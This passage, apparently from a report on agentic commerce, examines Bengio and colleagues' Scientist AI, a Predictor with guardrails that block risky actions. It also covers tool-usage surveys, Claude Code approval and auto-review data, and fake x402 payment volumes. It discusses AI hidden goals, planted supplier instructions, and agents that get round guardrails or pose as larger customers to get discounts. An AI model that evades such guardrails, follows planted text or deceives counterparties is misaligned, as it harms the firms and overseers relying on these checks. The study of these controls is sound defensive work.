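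A signed record could still help a supplier whose customer falsely denies having placed an order, whether or not an AI was involved. Card networks already partly address this with 3-D Secure, in which a cardholder's bank asks for confirmation of an online payment. 3-D Secure ties the approval to an amount and a merchant, whereas a checkout mandate also lists the goods, which a supplier of machine parts might value in a dispute over bore sizes. It is doubtful that this alone would justify installing a new system, since the supplier's own order confirmation contains the same list, although without the customer's signature.

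For purchases the user confirms, Mastercard is right that the records work, and the sceptics are probably right that few buyers or sellers would miss them. The case for the records is much stronger when software pays unattended, whether or not that software is an agent.

The purchasing firm has also built little of this itself. It stores a key, sets limits and asks employees to sign. A supplier that adopts AP2 has to sign its orders, verify mandates and issue signed receipts, but its payment processor can do the verification. A Visa executive told VentureBeat that the Trusted Agent Protocol was "no-code functionality" for merchants, although some may need to connect to Visa's systems. If people went back to making every payment themselves, most of the loss would therefore fall on card networks, payment processors and the makers of shopping agents, so a survey of purchasing departments would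 not measure it.

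## Design papers: how an advice-only AI could direct or check actions

The interfaces, permission systems and payment protocols described so far would mostly accept orders from a fixed program that acts on an AI's advice. Their specifications don't cover what that AI should be like, or when the program should follow its advice. The designers of Scientist AI have worked on both questions. They described the idea without equations in a 2025 paper and tried to prove part of it in a 2026 paper.

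### Answers in the form of probabilities

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues divided Scientist AI into two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, always with a probability. If the purchasing firm asked whether the BRG-204 bearing would fit its press, the machine might return 0.97. It would keep no memory of the question.

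The 2026 paper describes a single Predictor, written Q. A question consists of a statement y and a context x, and

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D),

where D is the training data. The quantity on the right is a Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, one would give every possible theory a starting weight, with more for shorter theories, and then shift the weight towards the theories that best explain D. The posterior is how probable those theories together make y. Nobody can do this exactly for theories about the whole world, so a neural network would approximate it.

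Each question has only one correct value of P, unless its context is impossible. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden goal could determine which one the AI gave.

A component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as "the drawing specifies a 20-millimetre bore". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system can average its answer over several sets of statements. An employee can then read the statements to see where the 0.97 came from.

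Before training, software would label every item of data. Measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as something somebody said. If the supplier's catalogue lists the BRG-204 as fitting every press built since 1990, the software would record only that the catalogue contained this claim on a certain date, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it is true. The designers want the Predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

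The labels might also weaken planted text, because a catalogue entry reading "rank this supplier first" would be labelled as something a supplier wrote, not treated as an instruction. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker could still corrupt the training data or the labelling software. They haven't written that software yet, and their paper gives requirements for it but no algorithm.

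### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Suppose a developer trains an AI to rank suppliers and rewards it whenever an employee accepts the supplier it ranks first. The AI could earn the reward by ranking suppliers accurately, but also by putting the employee's favourite at the top.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require that no part of the training reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. The rule also covers choosing between saved versions of the model, so a vendor that tried two versions on customers and kept the one that led to more orders would break it. LawZero's plain-language summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents this rule as the core of the safety case.

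Developers can still learn from results. If the bearing arrives late, they can add that fact to the data for a later training run, as an ordinary record. The Predictor can also learn to forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers. But it can't be rewarded for causing one effect rather than another.

Releasing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose hundreds of firms ask whether the supplier will run out of BRG-204 this week. A forecast of 90 percent might start a rush that empties the shelves, and a forecast of 10 percent might leave them full, so either could come true. The 2025 paper proposed asking the question as if nobody would see the answer. The 2026 version uses an answer that stays correct after its release, and if there are several, the code around the Predictor chooses one by written criteria.

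The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit even when a guardrail checks its answers. In simplified notation,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

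These numbers are invented, and the paper acknowledges that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. It argues that R is likely to be small because serious harm would require many mistakes in the same direction. In one example, harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a one-in-a-hundred chance and all 10,000 were independent, the share would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

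Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only to give a sense of scale. It is very sensitive to the assumption of independence, which their theorem doesn't make. If a single misconception about depression caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be closer to one in a hundred. They propose testing the claim that R is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

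### Keeping decisions in readable code

A Predictor can't order anything. The code that calls it, and turns its probabilities into actions, is the scaffold. The designers want any agency the system needs to be there, where people can read and audit it. For the machine part, a scaffold might look like this:

```
offers = search_parts("BRG-204")
good   = offers where Q(part fits press | records, offer) >= 0.95
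best   = cheapest offer in good

if there is no best offer:                ask_manager; stop
if best.price > 500:                      ask_manager; stop
if best.supplier is not approved:         ask_manager; stop
if excess_risk(ordering best) >= 1:       ask_manager; stop

place_order(best)
```

The Predictor estimates whether each part fits and how risky the order is. It receives no list of tools and doesn't choose what happens next.

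The 2026 paper permits the system to use tools to improve an answer, provided that each tool call reduces the error on the current question and its result enters the Predictor only as information. New documents must go through the labelling software first. If a trained component chooses the searches, its developers must define success as better predictions, not as an effect in the world. The first line of the scaffold could meet these conditions, since it only looks up offers. The last line makes a purchase, which does not improve accuracy, so it has to follow from the written rules above it. The paper leaves the design of a complete agent on top of the Predictor to later work.

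### The guardrail on a 480-dollar order

The fourth test in the scaffold is the guardrail. Someone at the firm first chooses a harm, H, and the guardrail estimates how likely H is if the firm orders and if it abstains. Both estimates use the context c, which can include earlier orders. The excess is

logit Q(H | c, do(order)) − logit Q(H | c, do(abstain)),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. The term "do" means that the question is about the effects of placing the order, not about what an order is evidence of. Firms often buy bearings because a machine has broken down, so seeing an order makes a breakdown more likely to have happened, but placing one doesn't break the machine.

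If the excess reaches a threshold, α, the guardrail blocks the output. In the paper's formal version, this rule determines whether to release one of the Predictor's own answers. The example here applies the same rule to an order.

Let H be the event that the firm loses money to a fraudulent seller this month. If the firm abstains, the risk is 0.1 percent, from other purchases already under way. One approved supplier's website moved to a new address last week, and ordering there would raise the risk to 1 percent. That raises the log-odds from −6.9 to −4.6, an excess of about 2.3. With α = 1, the guardrail blocks the order and the scaffold sends it to the manager. At a supplier whose address hasn't changed, the risk is 0.2 percent, the excess is about 0.7 and the order passes. The price and supplier checks would have let both orders through.

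The table adds two more cases with invented numbers.

| Case | Risk if the firm abstains | Risk if it orders | Excess | Result with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier with a new web address | 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Blocked |
| Supplier with its usual address | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | Passes |
| Very rare harm | 0.001% | 0.01% | 2.3 | Blocked |
| Common harm | 10% | 20% | 0.8 | Passes |

The last two rows show that the rule depends on how many times larger the risk becomes. When risks are small, α = 1 allows an order to multiply them by up to about 2.7. The guardrail therefore blocks the order in the third row, which adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, but allows the order in the fourth, which adds ten percentage points. This suits catastrophes, where any multiplication of a tiny risk is alarming, better than everyday purchasing. The 2025 paper's guardrail instead blocks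 an action when the probability of harm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5 percent, it would block the first and last orders and allow the other two. A firm could apply both tests.

The formula doesn't account for the size of a loss, because H either happens or it doesn't. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each blocked order, at 40 dollars an hour. Checking a hundred orders like the one in the first row would take nearly 17 hours and cost about 670 dollars, but would save only about one payment of 480 dollars, even if the manager caught every fraud. The firm would do better to define H as a loss of more than, say, 10,000 dollars, and let its refund policy handle smaller losses such as the bearings.

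The threshold also has to allow for errors in the Predictor's estimates. If the engineers think the excess could be off by half a unit, they should lower α to 0.5, and the guardrail would block the ordinary order too.

Small risks can add up. If the firm places fifty ordinary orders in a month and each adds 0.1 points to the risk, the chance of fraud rises to about 5 percent, an excess of 4 points over placing none. No single order would have an excess above 0.7 points. Later orders would look safest because the comparison already includes the risk from earlier ones, and the fiftieth would have an excess of only about 0.02 points.

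Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the system's whole run of decisions. They say someone must check or assume that the individual tests keep the total within that limit. They mention a risk budget shared among the decisions as one option, but leave the details to future work. Payment systems already do this with money, for example when a signed mandate caps the total for a series of purchases.

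The comparison with abstaining also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. If the press has stopped and the firm is losing 1,000 dollars an hour, blocking the order is expensive, and a guardrail that checks only for fraud won't account for that loss. According to the paper, such cases need a separate analysis.

### Three jobs, different assets

The same Predictor could judge what another AI proposes, advise a person, or supply estimates to a fixed program.

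An advice-only AI acting as a judge would leave the agent in place. The 2025 paper describes how this would work when the rules are vague. Suppose the firm forbids buying from companies "under investigation", and a regulator is investigating the supplier's parent company. The guardrail would consider the plausible readings of the rule and estimate the probability that the order breaks the rule under at least one of them. It does under the broad reading, so the guardrail would probably block the order until somebody clarified the rule.

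The permission system would need a point where it can hold each action until the advice-only AI returns its verdict, and a gateway already provides one. Logs might become more valuable. Iulian Serban, LawZero's head of research and development, expects Scientist AI to analyse the "actions, responses and history" of other AI systems, so it would need a record of that history.

The judge would add a cost, though. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so that the agent can't easily get round it. A firm with a powerful purchasing agent therefore couldn't rely on a small, cheap checker, and checking every action could raise its computing bill considerably.

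When the Predictor advises a person or a fixed program, the results for the assets are similar to those in the earlier comparisons. The table compares these two jobs with the judge's.

| Asset | Judge of an agent's actions | Adviser to a person | Predictor called by a fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interfaces | Agent uses all of them | Read tools only | Program uses both kinds |
| Identity | Agent's identity stays | Needed for private data | Moves to the program |
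| Permissions | Needed, with a pause for the verdict | Limits on what the AI can read | Needed |
| Payment systems | Agent keeps using them | Mostly the ordinary checkout | Program uses them |
| Reorganised workflows | Staff also handle blocked orders | Staff return to buying | Staff handle exceptions |

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem addresses the danger that the Predictor itself acquires hidden goals in training. LawZero says the theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

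Honest mistakes matter most in the purchase of the machine part. The argument for a small R applies to harms that need many coordinated errors, but a single error is enough to buy a bearing with the wrong bore. A Predictor with no hidden goals could be wrong about the bore because the supplier's drawing was out of date. The paper measures safety against what the data support, so it wouldn't count this as a failure. The firm would still need its spending limit, its approved suppliers and a way to return the part.

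A dishonest employee could misuse the Predictor by asking which invoices managers approve without reading, and get an accurate answer. The guardrail might block the answer, but the theorem does not cover cases where someone removes the guardrail.

The theorem covers a single Predictor and excludes larger systems, including the simple scaffold in the example. It therefore doesn't cover a Predictor connected through such a scaffold to infrastructure built for agents, or dealings between two firms' Predictors. LawZero says its current research includes extending the work to agents.

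The proof may not apply to the first products either. The 2025 plan was to first adapt existing language models into guardrails, which the authors expected to be imperfect. The 2026 argument assumes a Predictor that starts without a pretrained language model, because such models learn by imitating people. If LawZero sells an adapted language model first, customers will have to judge it by its test results.

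### A readable program that is still an agent

Putting the agency in code doesn't remove it. The 2026 paper concedes that a scaffold could call both the Predictor and an untrusted agent, and that the system as a whole might then be an agent. A scaffold doesn't even need a second AI for this:

```
until the part arrives:
    step = the action Q rates most likely for an expert buyer
    do step
    add the result to the records
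```

Bengio and colleagues warned about almost exactly this misuse in 2025. The program is shorter than the first scaffold and just as easy to read, but nobody could tell from it whether the system will place an order, haggle with the supplier or pose as a larger customer to get a discount. The Predictor might have no goals of its own and still accurately predict what a lying buyer would do.

The authors reply that the choices outside the Predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria, and that a guardrail can check each output. Both would help, but a criterion can be explicit and still leave every decision to the model. A more useful test is whether an auditor can list, from the code alone, everything the program might do. The first scaffold can only search, ask a manager, or place an order of up to 500 dollars with an approved supplier, but no auditor could finish such a list for the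 second.

The test also shows a trade-off for firms that own agent infrastructure. A looser scaffold will use more of that infrastructure, since an open-ended program needs many tools, broad permissions and flexible mandates, but it will also give up more of the safety that was the reason for switching.

### Whether guardrails entrench agents

Scientist AI's first planned use is as a guardrail for agents, so it assumes that firms will be using agents. A good guardrail would make agents safer to use, so more firms would adopt them and build around them. The firm in the earlier example loses 230 a year by giving up its agent, so it would switch to advice if it expected the agent's mistakes to cost 250 a year. If a guardrail costing 50 a year halved those losses to 125, keeping the agent would cost 175, less than the 230 lost by switching, and the firm would keep it.

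This is a good result for mistakes that cost only the firm money. It is more worrying if the agent poses a risk to other people and the guardrail reduces that risk less than it reduces the firm's own losses, because the firm has little reason to count the risk to others.

Bengio and colleagues present the guardrail as a pragmatic measure in case society builds powerful agents despite the risks. They don't claim that it would make such agents completely safe, especially if an agent hides its goals. A guardrail could also make it easier for a firm to switch to the fixed-program arrangement later, because the firm would already have a list of harms, staff who deal with blocked orders and a gateway that waits for a verdict. It would still have to replace the agent's judgement with rules, and a guardrail that works well would give it less reason to pay for that.

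### The pressure to let the adviser act

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AIs limited to giving advice would lose out to AIs that act. AIs that act would have a commercial advantage because they don't have to wait for a person to approve their suggestions. Branwen also argued that agency makes an AI more intelligent, because the methods that teach a system to choose actions can also teach it what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem. On this view, an AI that can't make these choices would give worse advice.

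Scientist AI's designers respond to the point about intelligence by proposing that information come from searches and databases the scaffold controls. A trained component can choose the searches if its only reward is better predictions. In the 2025 paper's similar proposal for science, the system would estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty between competing theories, and people would carry out the most informative ones. In purchasing, it might estimate that asking the supplier for a current drawing would reduce its uncertainty more than another search for prices. Nobody has measured how much worse this would work than an agent that learns freely from its own actions.

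The commercial point is harder to answer. For routine orders, a fixed program can be as quick as an agent. But if the supplier discontinues the BRG-204 and offers a substitute that needs a different seal, an agent might order both parts, while the program would stop and ask the manager. Firms that often face such surprises would lose more by switching from an agent to a program. Vendors of agents can also train on the results of live use, which the rules for the Predictor forbid within a training run. Customers pay for more than accuracy, so a commercial disadvantage could remain even if, as LawZero says, its design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

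In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination could resolve this. They disagree with Branwen mainly about whether people can resist that pressure. If Branwen is right, few firms will choose an advice-only AI while their rivals use agents, even if every interface and payment credential works perfectly with a fixed program. Firms' preference for agents therefore wouldn't be evidence that the investments would be stranded.

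### No working system yet

Nobody has publicly shown a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading commercial models. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and its authors say they haven't tested their argument that the Predictor could match the predictive range of a standard language model using the same data and computing power. When LawZero announced its government funding in September, it described Scientist AI as still in development and said it would build dedicated computing capacity in Canada with the companies Hypertec and 5C.

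Before LawZero has a product to show, a firm could run the first scaffold on last year's purchases, using an ordinary language model with no tools in place of the Predictor. It could then count how many orders the program would have placed and how many it would have sent to the manager. Those counts would help the firm estimate what its workflows and payment credentials would be worth after a switch, but they wouldn't show whether the probabilities were honest.

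## Usage measurements: what the tools and payment systems are used for

A firm could measure how much it depends on AI that acts on its own by going through its logs and marking every step that a person or a fixed program could have taken instead. Few firms would publish the result, so outsiders have to rely on public traces, such as software downloads, blockchain payments and visits to online shops, and on what AI companies release about their own customers. These sources measure different things, and some of the largest totals turn out to be much smaller when examined closely.

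### What the published tools do

The broadest survey of agents' tools is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It covers 19,388 servers that offer 177,436 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers published them between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein started with 73,338 candidate servers, mostly from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then removed duplicates, entries that no user had starred, and anything that a language model judged not to be a real server.

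The language model then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, as `search_parts` does in the machine-part example. Reasoning tools analyse data or plan, and include calculators and simulations. Action tools change something outside the AI system, as `place_order` does. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's 81 percent of the time.

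Some published tools may never be used, so Stein also collected monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the two public libraries from which programmers usually install such software. The counts covered 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. The table compares what developers published with what people downloaded over the whole period.

| Class | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
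|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent by February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, their share rose from 21 to 71 percent.

Most of this activity is software development. Stein matched each tool to a US Department of Labor list of work tasks, and software and IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Purchasing would fall under business management, finance and customer service, a combined category with 18 percent of the tools but only 5 percent of server downloads.

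Stein also separated narrow tools, which connect to one service, from general-purpose tools, which let an AI control a web browser or run any code. General-purpose tools were only 14 percent of those published, but their share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 percent, and 94 percent of those downloads were of tools with some ability to act. By contrast, 95 percent of the perception tools that people downloaded connected to a particular source. This classification is less reliable than the first, because human checkers agreed with the model only 72 percent of the time.

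If AI stopped acting, narrow tools such as `place_order` would remain more useful than browser tools, because fixed programs work well with narrow tools and badly with browsers. However, a firm spends almost nothing to install somebody else's browser tool, whereas a narrow connection to its own stock system may have taken weeks to build. The tools that depend most on AI that acts may therefore be the ones whose loss would waste the least money.

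Replacing narrow tools is probably getting easier too. Stein looked for signs that AI coding agents had helped write each new server in its first month, such as a credit line in the code's history. The share with such signs rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026, and would be higher if it included unlabelled help. An agent that can write a tool quickly can also rewrite one to return data that a fixed program can read. But a coding agent is itself an AI that acts, so a firm that gave up agents everywhere would have to do this rewriting with an AI that only suggested the code.

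### What a download leaves out

Stein's data counts downloads, which record installations and not tool calls, so the rise to 65 percent can't show that agents now spend most of their time changing things.

Suppose the machine-part supplier's server offers `search_parts`, `place_order` and `cancel_order`, and the purchasing firm installs it once. In a month the firm's AI searches 300 times, orders twice and never cancels. Stein's method treats one installation as one use of every tool on the server, so it records one perception use and two action uses, although more than 99 percent of the calls were searches. The method can also understate the share of actions, if a server has ten perception tools and one action tool that the firm uses constantly.

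Some users also install servers more often than others. Someone who sets up a fresh virtual machine for each coding job may install the same server every time. A company that connects its AI to a server on the supplier's own computers installs nothing, so its use isn't counted, however many parts it buys. A real machine-part supplier would probably offer its tools this way. Stein checked the downloads against Smithery's own usage counts, which include servers of this kind, and found that IT tools made up 80 percent of use, compared with 90 percent of downloads. Stein warns that the download figures may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what firms run every day.

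Stein's scheme also counts website interaction and running code in a sealed-off test area as action. An AI that clicks through four pages to find the price of a bearing is therefore using an action tool, even though it changes nothing and an advice-only AI would need the same information. Firms that wanted to limit their AI to advice could not remove two-thirds of their tools and assume that the rest would be enough.

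Most importantly, researchers can't tell from an installation whether an agent, a manager or a fixed program decides on each call. They need to look at the calls and their context.

### How often people approve

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API, the interface other companies use to build products on its Claude models. Claude then judged each call's risk and how independently the agent seemed to be working. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field had more than a few percent.

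About 73 percent of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

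On their face, these figures suggest that most use of agents' tools is already close to the arrangement in which the AI advises and a person acts, but they rest on Claude's guesses from the text around each call. A customer may have had staff check the work afterwards, where Anthropic couldn't see it, and some of the riskier calls may have been tests in which no money or data moved. "Involved in some way" could mean anything from reading every line to having typed the original request.

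Anthropic can study the use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, more closely because it can follow whole sessions. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users had moved from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in, and they interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users.

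Letting an agent act and correcting its mistakes afterward works for code, where a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. A purchasing manager could likewise let an agent order parts and then cancel any wrong orders, as long as the supplier accepts cancellations.

When people approve each step, they may not be deciding much. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. As of June, 48 percent of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let it run almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

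A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data might refuse more often, but this doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily.

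Users respond differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole job. They reject 39 percent of plans. Some of those rejections are probably requests for small changes, and a programmer may also read a plan more closely because it comes up once instead of fifty times. The difference still matters for advice-only AI, because people evidently read a plan as a recommendation but treat a permission prompt as an interruption to get past quickly. A firm that replaced its purchasing agent with a ranked list of three bearings, and had an employee choose, would probably get more judgement from that employee than if the employee only approved the agent's orders.

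It would also pay for the employee's time, and users of Claude Code have shown that they would rather not spend that time. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most of them to approve actions. On individual and small-team plans, a trained model now reviews each action by default, blocks those it classifies as dangerous and allows the rest. In the test with the paid testers' prompts, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on several plans.

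The developer Simon Willison accepts that the automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands (116 of 1,053 in the experiment). Anthropic both ran the experiment and sells the product, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

This check has the same role as LawZero's planned guardrail, and what happened after users adopted it is some evidence for the worry that guardrails entrench agents. Anthropic presents the check partly as a way to leave its models running for hours, and reports that business users who adopted it submit about 25 percent more code changes. Keen users were probably quicker to adopt it, so the check can't account for the whole difference. But people who have stopped approving steps and now produce more have more to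 lose by going back to advice-only AI than they did a year earlier.

### Following the money on x402

Payments should be easier to measure than tool use, because it is clear whether a payment has been made. Stein found 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, many of them for cryptocurrency, but some of these servers may never have made a payment. The largest public record of actual payments is from x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for each request in stablecoins.

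Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them, in the 280 days up to 23 June 2026. The payments totaled 44.1 million dollars, an average of about 32 cents each. Supporters of agent payments have pointed to counts like this as proof that agents already buy and sell among themselves.

However, such counts are easy to inflate. The facilitator that relays each payment covers the network fee, so a person with two wallets can pay themselves a million times at no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that somebody could reproduce the entire count for about $355,583 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

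Investigators of fake trading usually look for activity that is too regular, round prices, and many accounts funded from the same source. Legitimate activity by agents can show all three. An agent that checks the price of a bearing every minute, at a tenth of a cent each time, makes regular payments at a round price. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account.

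Ling and colleagues therefore used a different test, which asks where the money ends up. In a genuine x402 sale, the seller receives the payment and no later step returns it to the buyer. If the money goes back to whoever filled the buyer's wallet, nobody has bought anything. The test works in stages:

1. For wallets that pay a busy seller, the researchers found out who first put money into them.
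2. They grouped wallets with the same unusual funder, or with addresses too similar to be a coincidence, and included the seller if it belonged to the same operation.
3. They followed the seller's receipts to see whether any left the group.
4. They classified each payment by whether the payer and the payee belonged to the same group.

| Class | What the trail shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
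| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a group that it never left | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and payee belonged to one linked group, but some money left it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payee was outside any group the researchers could link to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made almost all of the payments that wallets sent to themselves. They made 27 million in a campaign in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. In a less crude operation called lnpay, the funder put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address. The address received $415,765, of which 98 percent went back to the funder. About $7,000 went elsewhere, so Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious.

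Payments in the internal class aren't necessarily dishonest. A company that holds wallets for its customers might move money among them for good reasons, as a bank moves money between its own ledgers. Ling and colleagues don't claim that one person controls each group, only that nobody should count these payments as independent demand.

The researchers put genuine payments between 187,861 and 20.3 million dollars. The lower figure counts only payments to sellers that were outside the payer's group and listed in the protocol's public catalogue, where an outsider could see what kind of service the money was for. The upper figure counts every payment that was not provably fictitious. The researchers also trained models on human judgements of how fake payers behave, and the models flagged 88 percent of the payers in the unattributed class. That would put the true figure nearer the bottom of the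 range, but the people who made the judgements may have mistaken real agents for fake ones, and the researchers treat the result only as an estimate.

There also seem to be few active sellers. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base but only 811 distinct recipients, and 77 percent of the listings came from two companies' templates. Only 249 recipients had ever earned 10 dollars or more. When the researchers sent one unpaid request to each of the 910 listed hosts, 474 returned a payment request, as the protocol requires. A firm that wanted its purchasing software to buy price data through x402 would have had far fewer services to choose from than the catalogue suggests.

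In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used data collected on 3 August to count 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth 639,049 dollars. That is about 21,000 dollars a day, compared with an average of about 158,000 in the earlier study, which covered a different period and used a different list of facilitators. Jin and colleagues read the pattern as a market in many small, repeated services. Their method confirms that each payment was a real x402 transfer but doesn't test whether buyer and seller were connected, so lnpay's 337 wallets would also have looked like such a market.

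### Registered agents that offer no service

The ERC-8004 registries, where agents publish identities and collect ratings on a blockchain, pose the same counting problem. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 registered identities on 26 networks by August 2026. Three months earlier, Xiong and colleagues had examined about 173,000 registrations on the three busiest networks to see how many led to anything further.

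To get customers, an agent needs a valid registration file and at least one working service address. Only 3 percent of registrations on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had both, or roughly 12,000 agents in all. More than half of the Ethereum registrations had no link to a file. Nearly half of them were made in bulk, in transactions that each registered up to 182 agents.

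Among reviewers who rated agents, Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5 percent on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as coordinated fakes. Once they removed those reviewers' ratings, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left.

The August figures suggest that registering an identity and using it are separate activities. BNB Smart Chain had 62 percent of the identities that Jin and colleagues counted but 2 percent of the ratings. Base had 10.5 percent of the identities and 79 percent of the ratings, though those ratings deserve little weight if Xiong and colleagues' findings from May still held. Jin and colleagues counted fewer identities on Ethereum and Base in August than Xiong and colleagues had in May, presumably because they used a public index instead of reading the registries directly. Identities on BNB Smart Chain grew from about 90,000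 to 238,000, far too much for such differences to explain.

The registries should be a minor concern for a firm considering a switch to advice-only AI, because few people would be worse off without them if hardly anybody relies on them. The people who registered thousands of placeholders may have hoped that agents would one day need identities, but an unused identity earns nothing whether or not AI keeps acting on its own.

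### Card payments and the November sales

Card payments are a better place to look for ordinary purchases, though card networks publish less data than blockchains do. Mastercard gave its most recent full account on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports that Michael Miebach, the chief executive, said purchases by agents were in their "early days", with volumes not yet significant overall but rising week on week. The company expected holiday shopping to speed up that growth. It had just signed an agreement with OpenAI, and the shopping platform Shopify was already using Mastercard's Agent Pay system.

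In early December, Devin Corr, Mastercard's head of investor relations, told a conference that payments by AI agents were still at an early stage and not yet material, according to MarketBeat's *Mastercard Sees Healthy Q4 Spending, but Stronger Dollar Adds Revenue Headwind*. Corr said that most card issuers were ready and that agents could pay at any shop that takes Mastercard, unless the shop blocked them before they reached its website. Mastercard had also added Verifiable Intent, its signed record of what the customer asked for, to Agent Pay transactions.

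In most markets, Mastercard charges for the tokens that agent purchases use, so it has an incentive to make those purchases sound important. Its admission that the volumes are not yet material is therefore more believable than an enthusiastic claim would be. "Not material" is an investor's term, though, and at a company of Mastercard's size it could still mean a good deal of money.

Retail figures from the same weeks are very different. US shoppers spent 82.5 billion dollars online between 1 and 22 November, 9.1 percent more than a year earlier, according to Adobe data in etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026). Visits to shops' websites from AI assistants were up 127 percent. On Cyber Monday, the year's biggest day for online shopping, such visits were up 91 percent and ended in a purchase 72 percent more often than other visits, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits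 Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026).

Adobe's figure measures the use of AI for shopping advice. It counts a visit as coming from AI when a shopper clicks a link in an AI service and lands on the shop's site. The shopper then decides whether to buy and, if so, pays at the ordinary checkout. The Straits Times' *Necessities join gifts in US Black Friday shopping carts* (2026) describes the kind of help involved, such as making a holiday list, comparing styles and delivery dates, and looking for the best price. The figure would not include a purchase that an agent completed without sending anyone to the shop's website.

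The growth rates are also hard to interpret because Adobe didn't publish AI's share of visits or revenue. An increase of 91 percent might take AI from one visit in a thousand to about two, or from one in ten to about two in ten. The higher purchase rate doesn't prove that AI persuaded anyone, since a shopper who has already compared five televisions in a chatbot is closer to buying than one who clicked on an advertisement. Adobe also sells a product that helps shops track how their brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if retailers take this traffic seriously. However, its data are extensive. Adobe's *U.S. Holiday Shopping Season to Hit Record $275.1 Billion Online* (2026) says that its forecasts draw on more than a trillion visits to US shopping sites.

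Another widely quoted figure combines sales where AI only gave advice with sales where it acted. Salesforce, a business software company, forecast that AI tools, including agents, would influence 75.8 billion of the 357 billion dollars in worldwide online sales it expected for the week of 24 to 30 November, or 21 percent. A sale counts as influenced if AI played some part in it, so the figure could include purchases people made themselves after reading an AI recommendation. Treating the full 75.8 billion as sales made by agents would contradict Mastercard's account of the same season.

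Even if every unproven x402 payment were genuine, the protocol would have carried about $72,000 a day on Base. US shoppers spent about $3.75 billion a day online in November. The comparison is a little unfair, because people use x402 mostly to buy data and computing, but it gives an idea of how little losing x402 would affect commerce.

### Why tools and payments differ
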